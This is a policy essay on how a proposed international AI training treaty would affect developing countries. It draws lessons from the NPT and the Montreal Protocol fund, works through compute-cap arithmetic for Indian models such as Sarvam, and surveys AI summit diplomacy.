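Developing countries have gained much less nuclear electricity than many expected in 1968. Latin America has seven power reactors, in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, and Africa has two, both in South Africa. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa started building their seven reactors before joining the NPT, and only Mexico started as a member. India, outside the treaty, has more than twenty. Exporters' reluctance is only part of the explanation, since reactors are also very expensive and many poor countries have electricity grids too small for one. Russia has more recently lent Egypt and Bangladesh most of the cost of new plants, but for its own commercial and political reasons.

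The nuclear powers had somewhat under 40,000 warheads in 1968 and then built many more. In the regularly updated *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) put the peak at about 70,300 in 1986 and the total in early 2026 at roughly 12,187, a fall of more than 80 per cent from the peak and about 70 per cent from 1968. It is hard to give Article VI much credit for this, because the total rose for most of the treaty's first two decades and most of the reduction came in the 1990s, after the Cold War. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, add that arms control agreements had not required governments to destroy warheads, so governments could store some instead.

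The number of usable nuclear warheads has risen from a low of 9,272 in 2017 to 9,745 in early 2026, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The Swedish research institute SIPRI finds that the overall total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired weapons.

In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests, tried to enforce the duty to disarm at the International Court of Justice. Only its cases against Britain, India and Pakistan could proceed, because the other nuclear-armed states did not accept the court's jurisdiction. Two years later, the court dismissed the case against Britain on its president's casting vote, because it found that the two countries had not had a legal dispute when the case began. The court did not rule on whether Britain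 had negotiated in good faith.

### South Africa and the bargain of 1995

The NPT's initial 25-year term ended in 1995. According to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*, non-aligned members feared that a permanent treaty would let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals indefinitely without being held accountable. Many wanted to renew it for 25 years at a time. Under a "red light" version, the treaty would continue only if a majority voted to renew it. Under a "green light" version, it would continue unless a majority voted to stop it.

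South Africa, which had dismantled its nuclear bombs, joined the NPT only four years before the treaty's 1995 review conference, and its diplomats had never attended one. One of those diplomats, du Preez (2026), writes in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* that the foreign ministry first favoured an unlimited series of extensions of about 15 years, each requiring a positive vote. In February 1995 President Clinton and Colin Powell, America's recently retired top general, wrote to Nelson Mandela asking him to support making the treaty permanent.

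At a meeting in Pretoria that April, Deputy President Thabo Mbeki rejected any limited extension. He thought the treaty too important to put at risk, and compared freedom from nuclear annihilation to a basic human right. But he wanted South Africa's support to rest on principles with moral weight. Du Preez and a colleague, Peter Goosen, drafted them overnight. The foreign minister later told the conference that the principles would be a "yardstick" for judging every member's progress.

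Du Preez finds no evidence that American pressure changed Mbeki's mind, though he is hardly a neutral witness. His memory of the episode also differs from that of Abdul Minty, an adviser at the Pretoria meeting. Minty told an interviewer for the Wilson Center (2017) that the government chose permanence after consulting very widely, but Du Preez remembers him arguing at the meeting for a single fixed period.

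South Africa's formula made a vote unnecessary, but permanent extension might have won one anyway. Canada said it had collected 103 signatures in favour. However, two advocacy groups that studied delegations' statements found only 63 to 73 clear supporters of unconditional extension, and about 92 delegations that preferred something else or were undecided.

On 11 May 1995 the members made the treaty permanent without a vote. The Acronym Institute, which followed the conference, describes the extension as part of a "politically binding package" that included the principles and a stronger review process. The extension itself had legal force under the treaty, so the non-nuclear states in effect traded a legal right to reconsider the treaty for political promises.

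The nuclear powers promised to complete a test ban by 1996, to start talks at once on a ban on producing bomb material, and to make "systematic and progressive" cuts in their arsenals. They also supported a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The test ban treaty was completed on time but is not in force, and neither the ban on producing bomb material nor the Middle East zone exists. In 2000 a group of middle powers that included South Africa, Brazil and Mexico won agreement to 13 further steps, among them an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear powers to eliminate their weapons. Du Preez now considers the key agreements of both conferences "long forgotten, if not shredded".

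The 2015, 2022 and 2026 review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) all ended without agreement. In May 2026, negotiators removed or weakened a line recalling that the treaty's indefinite extension does not mean indefinite possession of nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The revised text still failed because of disagreement over Iran. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) concludes that rhetorical support for the treaty remains strong but "follow-through has been weak".

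Many critics of the 1995 decision to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent concluded that non-nuclear states should never have given up periodic renewal. Du Preez agrees that permanence eroded their leverage. But he points out that with periodic renewal, the treaty could have come up for a decision in 2022, when its members might well have failed to agree. Non-nuclear states would then have lost their protection against one another, so their threat to let the treaty lapse was never entirely believable.

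An AI treaty could let the leaders' privileges expire while its limits on dangerous training stayed in place. For example, it could let the United States and China keep their existing models above the cap, and their control of the Executive Council, for only five years unless other members voted to renew these privileges. The two countries would no doubt resist such a clause, but they would find it harder to ignore than a list of principles.

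### India, China and the ozone fund

In the 1980s scientists confirmed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, were damaging the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrialised countries agreed to cut their use of CFCs. Developing countries that used little of them received a ten-year grace period. According to edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs*, this was because they needed time to find money and alternative technologies.

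India and China did not join. They used very few CFCs per person, but hundreds of millions of their citizens were likely to buy refrigerators in the coming decades, which could have offset much of the rich countries' cuts. Both wanted money and technology before they would accept limits.

Developing countries got a firm offer in London in June 1990. The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990) proposed a fund to pay "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of switching from ozone-depleting chemicals to alternatives. The money had to come on top of existing aid. Governments agreed on $160 million over three years, with up to $80 million more if India and China joined. Britain explicitly tied part of its contribution to participation, offering at least $9 million, and $15 million if other major users of the ozone-depleting chemicals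 joined, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*.

A year later China announced that it would join, and the members raised the fund to $200 million at the same meeting, a British minister told parliament (Hansard, 1991). Thirteen developing countries had joined since the London meeting, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. India joined in 1992.

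The early payments were disappointing. In the mid-1990s, India Environment Portal's *The phase continues* reported that India had received just over $10 million of the roughly $2 billion it had expected for its phase-out, and that several rich countries were trying to shorten the grace period. An Indian official at that time could reasonably have put the fund in the same category as Article IV of the NPT.

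But donors kept paying into the fund, which had paid out about $900 million by July 1999, when developing countries had to stop increasing their use of CFCs. China ended almost all its CFC production in 2007 and India in 2008, both ahead of the 2010 deadline. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040. In 2018, though, researchers discovered that someone was producing one of the banned gases again, and they traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell soon afterwards.

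### Why the donors kept paying

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund started work in January 1991, eight and a half years before the first limit on developing countries' CFC use took effect. If donors had stopped paying during that time, those countries could have found out before they had to limit their use.

The London amendment also made developing countries' duties depend partly on receiving funds and technology. A government that could not comply because these had not arrived could notify the treaty's secretariat. The other members then had to discuss the matter at their next meeting and could not start proceedings against that government in the meantime. The NPT has no such clause linking the non-nuclear states' duty not to acquire nuclear weapons to Articles IV or VI.

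Donors and developing countries share control of the Multilateral Fund. Developing countries hold seven of the 14 seats on its executive committee, and a contested decision needs a majority in both groups. Members refill the fund every three years. According to the fund, they start from an expert panel's estimate of how much money developing countries need to comply. The estimate is published, so anyone can compare a donor's offer with it. The agreed budget for 2024–26 was $965 million.

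The donors also had selfish reasons to pay. Indian and Chinese restraint protected the donors' citizens from skin cancer, and some of the donors' chemical companies sold the substitutes. Restrictions on trade with non-members gave developing countries a reason to join besides the money.

AI negotiators can copy only some of this. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, credits the fund and the rules on technology transfer with much of the protocol's success, but warns against treating it as a general model. One difficulty for AI is working out how much to pay. An accountant can calculate the difference in cost between two kinds of refrigerator, and both keep food cold. A country that gives up training large models has no equivalent product to buy, and nobody knows what its models would have been worth.

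Suspending a state's duties when the money fails to arrive would also be more dangerous for AI than for CFCs. If one country used CFCs for a few more years, the harm was limited. If a country could exceed a cap on AI training whenever a donor paid late, the treaty might fail when it was most needed. It would be safer for the leading states to deposit several years of payments before the cap took effect, and to let members suspend lesser duties if the money ran out.

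The donors' motives may be the largest obstacle. The donors in London needed India and China from the start, but the founders of an AI treaty could manage without India for a few years and without Fiji for much longer. States with little power to disrupt the treaty would have to rely on bigger ones to bargain for a fund that covered everyone, as India and China in effect did for smaller countries.

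### What AI's leaders could offer

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes sharing AI resources and setting up a joint laboratory to attract states that might not otherwise sign. It also notes an argument that leading states might like sharing resources because it would help them expand their markets.

Others think rich countries owe these benefits to everyone, whether or not a treaty exists. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that every person has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. It gives five grounds, including human rights, the luck of where someone is born, and the shared body of knowledge that inventors draw on. It treats this claim as separate from any right to help govern the technology. If this is right, the leading states would have trouble using benefits to bargain, because people would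 keep their claim even if their government refused to sign a treaty.

The main offers differ a good deal in how far a government could rely on them:

| Offer | Who pays | When it arrives | Can the giver withdraw it? | Does it spread the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing | Donor governments or cloud companies | Before or after the limits | Remote access, at once; delivered chips, no | Yes, if nobody checks what users train |
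| Training for specialists | Donor governments | Can start before | No | A little |
| Open models | The developer | Before, for models already published | No, but the developer can stop publishing | Yes, more than the others |
| International laboratory | Member states | Probably years after | Yes, if one state controls it | Mainly through theft and departing staff |
| Regional centres | Donors and host countries | Before, if donors build them first | Only upgrades and support | Little, with inspection |

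Funds of the usual size would not buy much computing power. At 2025 prices, the IAEA's entire technical cooperation budget for 2024 would have bought roughly 4,700 H100 chips, or about 31 for each country and territory the agency helps. The ozone fund's latest three-year budget would buy around 31,000, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. The $3 billion that Guterres has asked for would buy more, but it is also meant to cover skills and data.

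Training people is cheaper, and nobody can take back what they have learned, although some of them will emigrate. Xi's offer of 5,000 training places over five years comes to 1,000 a year, or seven or eight for each member of the Group of 77. By comparison, the IAEA supported 1,783 fellowships and scientific visits in 2024.

Open models are a permanent benefit, since nobody can recall a downloaded copy. But they are useless as a reward for signing, because countries that don't sign can download them too. They also carry the most risk, since users can remove a model's safeguards and train it further. Sharing older, well-tested models would be reasonable, but publishing the best ones would undermine a treaty meant to halt dangerous development.

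An international laboratory would give its members a direct share in frontier research. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) suggests that such a body could distribute its results fairly among members but may have to choose its staff selectively to prevent misuse. Emerging powers might therefore have a share in the laboratory but very few of their own people working there.

Nuclear history gives reason to worry both to countries that share a technology and to countries that are promised a share. In the 1970s Iran bought a tenth of Eurodif, a uranium-enrichment company based in France. After the revolution of 1979 the new government cancelled Iran's orders, then changed its mind, but France refused to deliver any fuel. Iran's stake was worth little because Iran did not control the plant. Also in the 1970s, A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch supplier to another multinational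 enrichment project, took the project's centrifuge designs home, where they became the basis of Pakistan's enrichment programme. An AI model's weights would be easier to carry away than a centrifuge design.

Regional centres seem the best of these offers for a state that doesn't trust the donors. The machines would stand on its own territory or a neighbour's, run under local law and keep working for several years if relations broke down. Donors could finish the centres before the limits took effect, and inspectors could check how people used them. China has promised some AI application centres. A treaty would need to specify who pays for replacement chips, because a centre would gradually lose most of its value as its hardware aged.

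### Hosted models and dependence

Most people in developing countries don't need to own an AI model or the chips that run it. A hosted model stays on its developer's servers, and people use it over the internet without receiving the model itself or the means to train another. A doctor in Lagos can get help with a diagnosis, and a software company in Pune can use the same system as its American competitors. The developer can refuse dangerous requests and watch for misuse.

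A treaty could oblige the leading companies to give every member low-priced access to AI systems they host. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh expect advanced AI to require measures that include access free at the point of use. Governments could pay for this from a common fund. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative that would obtain or develop AI systems for groups the market neglects, with help from local businesses and governments. Hosted access could begin before any limits took effect and would cost much less than building data centres in a hundred countries. It would probably be enough for education, medicine and most office work.

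A supplier can cut off access to a model in an afternoon, as foreign users of Fable 5 learned in June 2026. A company might also do so for business reasons. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warns that developers may restrict access to stop rivals from imitating their models, which could block useful applications. Dependence would also weaken the treaty itself, because a government whose hospitals and tax offices ran on an American model would hesitate to accuse an American laboratory of breaking the rules.

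The IAEA has tried to solve a similar problem with reactor fuel. In 2019 it finished stocking a fuel bank in Kazakhstan with 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to load one large reactor. A member that meets the agency's inspection conditions can buy from the bank if its normal supply fails for political reasons. Donors, including the investor Warren Buffett, pledged about $150 million in advance. Some developing countries had feared that exporters would use the bank as an argument against letting anyone else enrich uranium, so the agency's board stated that members would keep all their existing rights.

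An AI version might hold sealed copies of current models in a few data centres outside the United States and China. Joint staff would run them for members if a company or government cut off access without following an agreed procedure. That procedure would have to allow for real emergencies, since officials said they withdrew the models in June because of a security problem. The reserve would also need constant renewal because, unlike uranium, which keeps for decades, a model can fall well behind within a year. Each new deposit would add another copy that could be stolen.

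India could already keep a weaker reserve of its own by downloading open models, so an international reserve would add only the difference in quality. That difference could be quite valuable to a hospital, but much less so to a government that, like India's, wants to develop its own models.

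## What limits on AI training would cost a developing country

A limit on AI training would affect a hospital that uses a model very differently from a company that builds one. The claim that AI limits obstruct development usually covers both of these activities and two in between, adapting someone else's model and training a national one. Each of the four takes a different amount of computation, so a limit can stop one without affecting the others.

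### Counting operations

For a language model, a simple rule gives a good estimate of the operations that count towards a compute threshold:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count toward the number of operations.

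A model with 100 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 operations. A model with 10 billion active parameters and the same number of tokens needs about 6 × 10^23. MIRI's draft treaty would ban the larger run, which is six times over its limit of 10^24. The smaller run would be legal, but American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve it because it is sixty times over the threshold for approval. A cap of 10^26 would not affect either run.

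The rule leaves out later stages such as reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks, so real totals are somewhat higher.

| Activity | Operations | Under the MIRI draft | Under a cap of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a finished model | No training | Allowed, with monitoring of larger clusters | Allowed |
| Adapting a model with 10 billion active parameters, using a billion tokens | 6 × 10^19 | Allowed without approval | Allowed |
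| Training that model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^23 | Allowed with approval | Allowed |
| Training one with 100 billion active parameters | 6 × 10^24 | Banned | Allowed |
| Competing at the frontier | Above 10^26 | Banned | Banned |

Most of what a developing country does with AI falls in the first two rows. For example, an Indian state government could adapt a model to its land records with less than one per cent of the amount of computation that requires approval.

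Still, the draft by Scher and colleagues could make finished models harder to use. It would let the Executive Council limit how many AI chips factories make each year, so that countries could replace old chips and expand modestly but not build up a stockpile. A country with plenty of data centres could manage under that limit, but Nigeria would need much more than a modest expansion to run AI for most of its people within its borders. A production limit might therefore harm Nigeria more than the training cap would.

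### India's own models

In early 2026 the Bengaluru company Sarvam AI released two models that Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) described as the largest India had trained from scratch. Sarvam trained both in India on government-provided computers. The operation counts below are based on figures in Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* and on the larger model's download page, *sarvam-105b-fp8*.

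| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Times over the approval level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B | 2.4 billion | 16 trillion | 2.3 × 10^23 | 23 |
| Sarvam 105B | 10.3 billion | 12 trillion | 7.4 × 10^23 | 74 |

Both runs would have been legal under the MIRI draft, but only with foreign approval. Sarvam's next model probably would not be legal. Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* reports that in July 2026 the company announced a model with more than a trillion parameters, which it hoped to finish within six months. If the model were trained on 12 trillion tokens, the cap would allow only about 14 billion active parameters. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, has 32 billion active ones. If Sarvam kept the same share of parameters active as in its 105B model, the new one would have about 100 billion.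 These two comparisons suggest that it would exceed the cap by a factor of between two and seven. The cap would therefore probably fall between the largest model India has described in detail and the one its leading developer is building.

Smaller projects would need approval too. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that the government has chosen 20 proposals for national models. In November, one of the first teams it selected launched Chariot-1, a model with four billion active parameters (Faisal, *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages*, 2026). A developer training a model of that size would need permission to use more than about 420 billion tokens, a small amount by current standards.

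Either inspector could refuse, and an American inspector would in effect be deciding whether a much cheaper competitor to American products could exist. Kanchwala reports that Sarvam charges $0.80 per million tokens for its 105B model, while OpenAI charges $4.50 for GPT-5.4 Mini. Inspectors might act fairly, but few Indian companies would want to rely on that.

The draft's limits on research could do Indian developers as much harm as the cap. Above 10^22 operations, they could use only methods on an approved list. Indian companies have fewer chips than their American rivals and try to compensate with better methods. Sarvam devised its own version of reinforcement learning, and Prokerala's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) mentions research on computational efficiency among Chariot-1's selling points. An article in the Deccan Herald argues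 that India has more to gain from models that are cheap to train and easy to adapt, but Scher and colleagues see such progress in efficiency as a danger.

### What India's public computers could do

By March 2026 the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, had made 38,231 GPUs (the processors that run most AI) available to start-ups and universities, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). A month earlier, the government had promised another 20,000, according to NeGD's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000*. If all 38,231 were H100s working together, they could perform 10^24 operations in about seven hours and 10^26 in a month. This is an upper limit, because the processors are of several types, belong to different providers and serve hundreds of projects.

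A training run at the draft's cap would also be cheap, at around 18 million rupees, or roughly $200,000. It would take about 280,000 H100-hours on the drafters' fairly optimistic assumptions, and the government's press office, PIB, gives the subsidised price as 65 rupees an hour. A start-up or a well-funded university group could afford such a run, so the cap would restrict many developers besides Sarvam.

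ANI reports that the mission had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects by July. If each project used an equal share for a single training run, each run could reach at most 1.4 × 10^23 operations. That is well below the cap but 14 times the level at which a run needs approval, so inspectors might have a long queue of runs to review in India alone.

India's public stock of AI chips is nevertheless only about 0.2 per cent of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide, although private companies in India own more. With or without a treaty, India would need foreign suppliers' consent to expand that stock.

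### Why the same cap falls unequally

The MIRI draft would let American and Chinese companies keep models trained with up to about a hundred times the computation an Indian company could legally use. The draft also restricts further training of those models, so the gap would stay roughly the same.

Without a cap, the gap might well grow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used for frontier models increases four- or fivefold each year, and India would have to expand at the same rate just to keep the gap from widening. India may therefore have no real chance of catching up even without a cap, but any chance it does have is worth something, particularly if those ahead suffer setbacks or run short of money.

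A cap of 10^26 would be much less unequal at first. Sarvam 105B used less than a hundredth of that, so the cap would bind American and Chinese companies years before it bound an Indian one. But it would also leave more of the danger in place.

Better methods complicate any fixed cap on training computation. Sarvam 105B took about a fifth as much computation to train as DeepSeek-R1. In Sarvam's comparison with the May 2025 version of R1, its model scored slightly higher on a set of competition mathematics problems (88.3 to 87.5) but lower on repairing real software (45 to 57.6). Kanchwala reports in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that Sarvam released an upgrade of the same size in November, with better reasoning and use of software tools.

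At the threefold yearly improvement that the drafters estimate, an Indian company could eventually match a frontier model of 2025 without ever exceeding the draft's cap. India would welcome this, but the drafters would regard it as a failure of the treaty. To hold capability steady, the treaty's technical body would have to cut the cap to a third each year:

| Years after the start | Cap that holds capability steady | Active parameters allowed with 12 trillion tokens |
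|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 14 billion |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 4.6 billion |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.5 billion |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.5 billion |

On this schedule, a repeat of the Sarvam 105B run would become illegal after just over three months, and a repeat of the 30B run after 16 months. The body's director-general could immediately lower the cap for thirty days, but would need the Executive Council's approval to lower it for longer.

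The research ban is partly meant to avoid this. If methods stopped improving, the cap could stay where it was, so a country that wanted to keep its right to train medium-sized models would have some reason to accept limits on research. That argument would be hard to make in Bengaluru, where the ban would take away companies' best way of competing with richer rivals.

### What AI may be worth to poorer economies

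The Reuters report in Dunya News that carried the World Bank's prospect of a century's development in a decade also gives a much lower estimate from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which thinks AI could make Sub-Saharan Africa's economy about 4 per cent larger over ten years under the right conditions. That is about 0.4 per cent a year. By comparison, a century of growth at 2 per cent a year would make an economy about seven times as large. The two institutions may be measuring different things, since development includes health and schooling, but their estimates are too far apart for a finance minister to plan sensibly around both.

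A new model can do little about the gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills that the World Bank says countries must close first. A clinic without reliable power gains almost nothing from better AI, but one with power and trained staff could already gain a good deal from today's models. *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low* (Basu, 2026) reports that 3.5 per cent of firms in India pay for AI software or subscriptions, compared with 23.1 per cent in the United States. Firms in both countries can buy much the same models, so the difference probably comes from cost, skills and how well the products suit Indian businesses.

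In farming, too, wider use of AI will depend more on phones, local advisers and willing buyers than on another generation of models. The Deccan Herald article reports that platforms using AI have improved prices and transport for nearly 1.8 million farmers, but India has well over 100 million farms. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Economic Survey Urges Reality Check on India's AI Strategy* explains that India's finance ministry, in its annual Economic Survey, also favours practical applications because they need less capital and raise productivity sooner.

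Some of the gains do depend on progress at the frontier. A better model can make up for skills that a country lacks, for instance by letting a farmer who cannot read ask questions aloud in Odia. New models also make a given level of quality cheaper. The greatest loss might come from slower research in other countries, since a halt that delayed a better malaria vaccine would hurt Africa far more than America. The MIRI draft's exemptions might cover some of this research, but the draft admits that it gives up some beneficial capabilities. Poor countries would probably lose little of this during a two-year pause, but they could lose a great deal if it lasted several decades.

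Limits on the leaders in AI might send some investment to India. Prokerala's *India likely to benefit from slowdown in AI investment cycle* (2026) reports that the fund manager SBI Funds argues AI has drawn capital away from most other assets, and that India could benefit if the boom weakened. EconoTimes' *India Could Gain From U.S. AI Spending Cooldown, Mittal Says* reports that the telecoms businessman Sunil Bharti Mittal thinks a cooling of American AI investment could give India room to attract data centres. Both were discussing markets rather than a treaty, and a limit on chip production would cancel part of the benefit.

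### Adoption or a slowdown?

Analysts in CNA's October 2026 report considered adoption India's more immediate concern because India is not yet advancing the frontier of AI. This seems right as a description of India's priorities, but it is a weak argument against a slowdown, because a country that has barely begun to use today's models loses less than others if new ones stop arriving.

A remark made a week earlier by Srikanth Velamakanni, the head of the software industry association Nasscom, supports this reply. He said Indian companies had five to ten years of AI implementation ahead of them even if innovation stopped that day, according to Business Today's *India Inc has 5–10 years of AI implementation runway* (2026). He also runs Fractal, which sells such work, so he has an interest in saying there is plenty of it. But if he is even roughly right, most Indian firms would be fully occupied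 with implementation during a five-year pause.

The analysts could answer that ministers have limited time and should spend it on electricity and training rather than on a treaty about other countries' laboratories. That is a fair point about where India should put its effort, but it is not a reason to oppose a slowdown that others arrange, provided Indian firms keep their access to existing models and chips.

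Adoption also makes a country more dependent on systems that may fail. An article in The India Forum (2026) argues that India should not "sleepwalk into AI adoption" while companies build superintelligent systems without enough regard for safety.

### The cost of having no limits

In November 2022 a ransomware attack forced the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in Delhi, the country's best-known public hospital, to work on paper for about two weeks. Scher and colleagues expect a period in which AI systems can attack critical networks before anyone has used AI to secure them. That period will last longest for poorly defended hospitals. A pause in training would give them time to strengthen their defences but would not remove the tools attackers already have.

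Jobs are the more familiar worry in India. The country's IT industry is worth around $300 billion and employs six million people (Singh, 2026, *How India’s IT sector is facing up to the AI threat*). Outlook Business' *How AI’s Productivity Boom Could Trigger a Consumption Crisis in India* reports that growth in the industry's employee costs fell from 19 per cent in 2022–23 to 5 per cent in 2024–25, and that the government's chief economic adviser has called AI "a stress test of our state capacity".

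Evidence of actual job losses is still limited. Lan (2026), in *Can India shake off the label of being ‘shorted by AI’?*, cites a net loss of 1,427 jobs in one quarter, or about one job in 4,200. Software exports grew by 8.2 per cent in the 2025–26 financial year. Companies seem to be hiring less rather than dismissing many people, and AI may not be the main reason, since demand for outsourcing also cooled after the pandemic.

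A training cap would only partly protect these workers. Their customers could keep automating work with existing models, and Indian IT firms would earn money by helping them. But the models would stop getting better at the tasks that still need people. That would give India time to retrain workers, few of whom could get unemployment benefits.

Other harms depend little on a model's size. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) argues that disinformation, biometric surveillance and exploitative data-labelling work fall disproportionately on developing countries, and that the evidence on these harms is poor. Governments can deal with much of this through their own laws and incident reporting, but neither would prevent a severe accident with a more capable foreign system.

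The two kinds of cost can be compared very roughly. A halt that cost an African country the entire 4 per cent gain in the IMF's estimate would still leave the country better off, counting only income, if it reduced the country's chance of losing everything by more than about four percentage points. If three-quarters of the gain came from models that already exist, a reduction of one percentage point would be enough. According to Scher and colleagues, many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent, though nobody knows how much of that a treaty would remove. The case for a halt would be much weaker if the World Bank's estimate were nearer the truth and most of the gain depended on models not yet built.

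## Whether emerging powers act together: AI diplomacy since 2023

Most developing countries would probably lose little from a two-year pause in AI training, so their governments have some reason to support one. A single government, even India's, has limited influence over companies in California or Hangzhou, but a group would have more. These governments have had many chances to act together since the first AI summit in November 2023.

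### What they can offer or withhold

| Source of leverage | How it could delay an agreement | How it could advance one | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN votes | Blocking texts in bodies that need consensus | Adopting texts by majority elsewhere | General Assembly resolutions are not binding |
| Users and markets | Buying from companies that break the limits | Making incident reports a condition of sale | Companies can serve users from abroad |
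| Engineers | Staffing projects banned elsewhere | Staffing inspectorates and testing institutes | Governments cannot choose where people work |
| Data-centre sites | Hosting companies that want to avoid limits | Admitting inspectors as a condition of building | Companies can pick another host |
| Minerals | Holding back ore | Very little | China does much of the refining |
| Hosting summits | Changing the subject | Putting limits on the agenda | The host cannot make anyone sign |

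A country can use access to its market as leverage without other countries' agreement. In April 2022 India ordered companies to report cyber incidents to its computer emergency team within six hours, and it could write a similar rule for AI. But the same order required providers of virtual private networks to keep records on their customers, and several, including ExpressVPN and Surfshark, moved their servers out of India rather than comply. OpenAI and Google want Indian users much more than those firms did, although many Indian users pay nothing, which lowers the cost of losing them.

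Data centres pose a similar problem. Google said in October 2025 that it would invest about $15 billion over five years in a site at Visakhapatnam, India. If India made foreign inspection a condition of such projects, the next company might build in Malaysia instead. The condition would work much better if several host countries imposed it together.

Indian citizens receive about seven in ten of the US H-1B visas that technology companies use to hire foreign specialists. This gives the Indian government limited power, because the US government decides how many visas to issue and in September 2025 imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications. India's engineers would be more useful as inspectors and model testers, jobs that few other emerging powers could fill in large numbers.

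Minerals are the weakest source of leverage. Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, suspended exports in February 2025 to raise the price, and the price rose. But cobalt goes mainly into batteries and alloys, and an AI chip needs hardly any. Indonesia's 2020 ban on exporting raw nickel ore led companies, mostly Chinese, to build smelters there. Neither country gained any say over how buyers used the metal.

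Delaying an agreement is usually easier than advancing it because a country can cause delay by doing nothing. India would only have to leave a data centre uninspected or withhold its consent in Geneva. To advance an agreement, a government usually needs others to adopt the same rule at about the same time.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | United States | China | What it offered on severe risks |
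|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | A warning of possible catastrophic harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | A plan to define thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | No | Yes | Little |
| Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations | Yes | Yes | A general call for secure AI |

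India and Indonesia signed all four texts, including the Seoul ministers' promise to work out when a model's capabilities would pose a severe risk without safeguards. Brazil signed at Bletchley and South Africa at Paris. None of these governments seems to have objected in principle to discussing extreme danger, at least while nobody proposed limits.

The Delhi text attracted the most signatures. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, a page on an Indian government information site, gives a later total of 91. The signatories agreed that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI is foundational to building trust" and to maximising AI's benefits. The Bletchley text had warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whereas the Delhi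 text treated safety largely as a way to get more people to use AI.

The declaration contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities across borders. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes seven pillars that the organisers called "chakras". *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists secure and trusted systems as one of them, alongside subjects such as economic growth, science and wider access to AI resources. According to Vikaspedia, the declaration also stresses respect for national sovereignty.

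India chose much of this emphasis. As host, it could set the agenda, and it preferred farming, health and education. BRICS Business Magazine's *The Indian Initiative* cites lawyers at Crowell & Moring, who saw the forum's new name as a shift from safety and regulation to practical impact. The magazine approves of the shift and says the organisers were responding to people tired of theoretical talk about existential risk.

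But India was not solely responsible for the change. France had already renamed the meeting an "action" summit, and the American vice president, JD Vance, used his speech in Paris to warn against excessive regulation. The United States refused to sign in Paris but signed in Delhi, very possibly because the Delhi text required so little of it. If India had insisted on limits, the summit might have produced a stronger text without an American signature.

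Emerging powers also led the G20, the group of large economies, which Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa chaired in turn from 2022 to 2025. In 2023, under India, G20 leaders endorsed a "pro-innovation" approach to AI that also took account of risks. In 2025, South Africa promoted an AI initiative for Africa at a summit that the United States boycotted. The four presidencies produced a good deal of text about access and development, but no proposal to limit frontier models.

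### The UN panel, the dialogue and the Security Council

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies on AI. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and civil-society groups. Neither body covers military AI or can impose rules.

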